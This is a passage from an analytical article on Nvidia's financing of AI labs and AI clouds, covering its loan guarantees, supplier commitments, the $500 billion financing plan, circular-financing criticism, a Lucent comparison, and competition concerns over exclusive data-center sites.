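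By late October, Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them. The increase may be connected with a second AI lab, whose credit Nvidia said in August it would support for nearly 2 GW of computing. At Ohio's rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, that support would come to almost $50 billion, so either the terms are much lighter or most of the commitment is still to come.

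Nvidia has promised far more to its own suppliers. These commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts all its commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The comparable July total, excluding guarantees, was $422 billion. If the $540 billion also excludes guarantees, commitments to suppliers account for almost all of the increase.

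### The $500 billion plan and Blackstone's two roles

In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. The six firms would set up "independent compute financing platforms" to let AI labs use expensive computers without paying the full price upfront. Nvidia expected to reach the $500 billion target "over time", and the plan still depended on final agreements.

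On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said a gigawatt of data center capacity now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia can earn about $40 billion with its Vera Rubin systems. At those prices, $500 billion would pay for about 8 GW, and Nvidia would receive about $330 billion. If the platforms financed only Nvidia's equipment, the same money would cover 12.5 GW. Huang's $60 billion figure is well above Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, so either capacity estimate could be too low.

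This plan would do more for chip sales than any of the four land deals because it could pay for the chips themselves. The companies have not published the terms that determine how much risk Nvidia would keep. If Nvidia had to cover the first losses on the computers, for example, the $500 billion figure would greatly overstate the risk to outside investors.

Blackstone is a major investor in Lancium and owns QTS, one of Lancium's tenants. If one of the new platforms financed the computers in QTS's buildings, Blackstone's funds could collect part of the land rent, the building rent and the payments for the chips on the same campus. Blackstone has not announced such an arrangement.

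That matters because Nvidia stresses that independent investors judge each deal. A firm that already owned the land and the building would have an extra reason to finance the computers, since an empty building would hurt its other funds. It would also have more to lose if the tenant failed. Blackstone's funds have different investors, so a decision that suits Lancium's shareholders could be bad for the investors whose money buys the chips.

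### Following a dollar

Critics call Nvidia's support for its customers circular financing, because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as chip sales. If Nvidia invests a dollar in an AI lab and the lab spends it on a new data center, about 67 cents returns to Nvidia as revenue, by Huang's figures. Nvidia records the shares it receives as an asset, so the investment does not reduce its profit unless the shares lose value. To an outsider, the chip sale looks the same as one to a customer spending its own money.

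Nvidia's investments have a noticeable but limited direct effect on its sales. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to late October. If two-thirds of that had come back as sales in the same period, it would have made up about 13% of revenue. The true share is probably lower, because some of those companies buy few chips and others spend the money over several years. But Nvidia's support can also attract loans and other investors, and this calculation leaves out any chips bought with that money.

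In the Lancium deal, by contrast, Nvidia's money goes to landowners, engineers, equipment makers and the utility, assuming Lancium issued new shares, as seems likely. None of it buys AI chips, which a tenant such as Oracle pays for once the campus has power. The investment makes later chip sales possible, but Nvidia earns nothing from the chips if the tenant chooses AMD.

In Ohio, the guarantee costs Nvidia no cash at the start. It helps SB Energy borrow money, which SB Energy spends on the site and buildings. OpenAI still has to find money for the chips, though some of that could come from Nvidia's investment in OpenAI or from the $500 billion plan. If OpenAI defaults and the site is worth less than promised, Nvidia pays the landlord, and that money does not return to Nvidia through chip sales. The guarantee is therefore not circular, but it still exposes Nvidia to a customer's finances.

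The AI cloud agreements, in which Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from companies that buy its systems, fit the criticism better. Nvidia records the sale when it delivers the systems, but pays any rent over the following years. If other customers take all the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and the demand was real. If no other customers take it, Nvidia will in effect have bought back its own chips in installments and paid part of the cost of the building and electricity. The agreements total $36 billion, less than a tenth of the roughly $424 billion in sales Nvidia expects this fiscal year, based on its first three quarters and its forecast for the fourth.

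Nvidia is also giving some customers longer to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, noted that the average time to collect payment had risen from 45 to 60 days and customers owed Nvidia $63 billion. Tunguz linked this to the growing share of sales to companies other than the large cloud providers. But according to its accounts, Nvidia gives customers with investment-grade credit 90 days to a year to pay. These customers are unlikely to default, so the longer terms affect when Nvidia is paid more than whether it is paid.

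### Why the losses could arrive together

Nvidia's shares in AI companies, its guarantees and its promises to rent computing capacity all depend on demand for AI computing. If that demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in those companies would lose value. AI clouds would struggle to find customers, so Nvidia would have to rent more of their capacity, and the Ohio guarantee would be more likely to cost it money.

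Parekh reported that in October shares in the AI clouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15–20% in one week, while the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. Dina (2026) reported that Nvidia was in talks to support another AI cloud, Firmus, after Firmus tried and failed to sell shares to the public. Investors' doubts about one of these companies can quickly make it more expensive for the others to raise money, and Nvidia may then have to choose between lending more support and losing customers.

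Suppose that in a slump, Nvidia's portfolio lost half its value, or about $50 billion, and Nvidia had to rent all the capacity in its AI cloud agreements for $36 billion. Suppose it also owed $57 billion in Ohio, as in the earlier example where the landlord recovered only 40% of the guaranteed value. The total would be about $143 billion, though Nvidia would get some computing for its rent. Nvidia's operations produced $74 billion of cash in the first half of this fiscal year, so the total is about what they would produce in a year at that rate.

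These costs would not all fall in the same year, and Ohio's would not start before 2028. But Nvidia's cash comes mainly from selling chips, the business a slump would damage, and unlike the central bank it is compared to, Nvidia cannot create money in a crisis. It also has $390 billion of supply commitments. It can cancel or reschedule some of those orders, but the rest could leave it with components it does not need.

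Nvidia's reported profit already depends partly on the value of its AI investments. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its pre-tax profit in the first half. If those shares fell, most of the loss would reduce later profits.

### How far the comparison with Lucent goes

Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, is a standard example of vendor financing going wrong. By late 2000, it had promised customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to about a quarter of its annual sales. Many of those customers were young telecom companies that needed investors' money to keep building. When investors stopped providing it, they could neither repay Lucent nor order more equipment. One of them, the wireless broadband company Winstar, owed Lucent about $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's annual sales fell by more than half within two years.

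Relative to sales, Nvidia's exposure is at least as large as Lucent's was. Its $118 billion of guarantees alone equals about 28% of expected sales this fiscal year. But Lucent was barely generating cash from its operations when it made its promises, whereas Nvidia could absorb a large loss. Much of the fiber telecom companies laid in the 1990s also sat unused, while Nvidia says every cloud it serves is using all of its chips. Shortages of its products make that claim believable for now.

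The comparison with Lucent fits Lancium especially badly because Lucent lent customers money to buy Lucent's equipment, while Lancium uses Nvidia's money to prepare land and power. If Nvidia lost its whole investment, the sites would still exist and another company could develop them. The investment could have inflated Nvidia's sales only if Lancium's tenants ordered chips they would not have ordered without it.

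In other ways, Nvidia has taken more risk than Lucent did. Lenders are repaid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia could lose everything on a share purchase when Lucent might have recovered part of a loan. AI chips also lose value faster than fiber in the ground. The power supply and buildings in Ohio should last much longer than the chips, which is one reason a guarantee on the site is safer than one on the computers.

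### Nvidia's answers

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, raised the criticism herself in August. "Some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She argued that the leading AI labs have real customers and are growing faster than they can borrow. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026) reported that Huang had also dismissed the concern, telling analysts that his only regret about investing in AI labs was not investing "more and sooner".

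Kress also played down the scale of the problem, saying she expected AI labs that need Nvidia's balance sheet to account for about a quarter of its business next year. That would still be about $180 billion if sales grow by 70% from $424 billion, as Nvidia forecast in August. The rest would come from customers that have investment-grade credit or are "backed by" a company that does. As she worded it, that group could include AI clouds that rely on Nvidia's own rental promises, because Nvidia has investment-grade credit too.

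Kress's defense of the money already spent is weaker. She said the nearly $50 billion invested in AI labs was a small fraction of the free cash flow expected over the same period. Yet in the first half of the fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, about 60% of its $70 billion in free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending). Some of that went to companies other than labs, but her statement is hard to reconcile with these figures unless she was counting several years of cash flow.

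Kress said of the AI cloud deals, "We're not making loans," and argued that Nvidia gets paid twice, once for the equipment and again from a share of the rent. For example, Nvidia might guarantee a cloud company at least $600 million a year from part of a data center and take a fifth of any revenue above that. Nvidia would receive $60 million if the company earned $900 million, but would owe $400 million if it earned only $200 million, though Nvidia could use the idle computers. Outside lenders provide the money, as Kress said, but they do so because Nvidia has taken on part of the risk.

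In November, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang left the post, gave more detail about when Nvidia would provide support. International Business Times reported that she promised to stay selective about future financing. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia's support applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Technopolis News applied this to Ohio, but the filing uses a clearer test there, since each guarantee generally starts with OpenAI's lease. Such conditions reduce the risk of paying for projects that never get built, but do little about the risk that a tenant fails after moving in.

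Nvidia's best evidence is that it cannot meet existing demand. In August, customers' forecasts implied that sales could double in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected supply to limit growth to about 70%. It was also raising prices, which a company with too few buyers would avoid. Customers may exaggerate their needs when chips are scarce, just as developers file extra requests for grid connections. Even so, Nvidia does not seem to need to finance its own market to maintain current sales.

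Outside investors have much more influence over demand than Nvidia does. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of it on computing. Nvidia's share purchases over a similar period equaled about a tenth of that. A collapse in investors' confidence would therefore do far more damage than Nvidia withdrawing its support, and the telecom bust remains a useful warning of that risk.

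If Nvidia can already sell everything it makes, these deals must be aimed mainly at sales in later years, and they may be partly meant to keep good sites from its competitors.

### Do the deals shut out other chips?

The exclusive campus in Ohio is the clearest case. Shortly after OpenAI presented a chip called Jalapeño, an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia was supporting companies that design competing products. Huang replied that such chips often serve one purpose in one cloud, while Nvidia's systems can train and run any model anywhere. If customers agree, Nvidia should win most of the space in Ohio without an exclusive contract, but the 20-year clause protects it if they change their minds.

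Broadcom could also be hurt, since it helps Google and OpenAI develop their chips. Google can build its own data centers, but it would have to compete with Nvidia's customers for sites and electricity. AMD depends more on other companies to house its chips. Nvidia reportedly put down a $150 million deposit at Abilene to keep AMD out of two buildings, which suggests that it already sees control of sites as a way to compete.

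Lancium's land appears to be open to all of them, because Nvidia holds only a minority stake. But a company planning a campus with Google's chips would have to tell Lancium how much power and cooling the chips need, and it might hesitate to share that confidential information if Nvidia had a seat on Lancium's board. Lancium could address this by keeping tenants' plans from Nvidia, but it has not announced any such rule.

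No competition authority appears to have publicly challenged any of the four deals. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's authority did express concern about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could restrict access to computing and make it harder to switch suppliers. They studied Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but the same questions apply to a chip supplier that finances its customers.

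American courts do not treat a long exclusive contract as illegal in itself. In 1961, the Supreme Court upheld Tampa Electric's 20-year agreement to buy all the coal for a power station from one supplier. The contract affected less than 1% of the relevant coal market, so competing suppliers had plenty of other customers.

The Ohio campus is a larger share of its market. Its first 4.25 GW would need 5–6 GW with cooling included, about an eighth of the AI data center capacity now running worldwide. The last phase may not open until about 2032, so that share will shrink if other companies keep building. A court would also consider Nvidia's dominant position and any other exclusive sites it had secured. The campus alone probably leaves competitors enough room. The case against Nvidia would be much stronger if it obtained similar terms at many of the sites with power available before 2030.

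Nvidia's main defense is that its support creates capacity nobody else would finance. If the Ohio campus would not exist without the guarantee, AMD has not lost a site there. The argument is plausible because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, and no other company is known to have offered comparable support for the site. It is weaker for Lancium, which had other sources of money. Nvidia's investment may have helped Lancium expand faster, but another investor might have done the same.

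The deals can also increase competition in cloud computing while protecting Nvidia's position in chips. AI clouds give cloud users an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design their own chips. Helping AI clouds grow makes Nvidia less dependent on large customers that are also becoming competitors. Kress expected AI clouds to have 8 GW of installed capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds and to industrial and business customers were $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, almost three times as much as a year before.

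Even in Ohio, the need for financing does not fully justify how long the exclusivity lasts. An exclusive right that was certain to end with the guarantee would still have rewarded Nvidia for taking the risk, and OpenAI could have chosen its chips freely once its own credit was strong enough.
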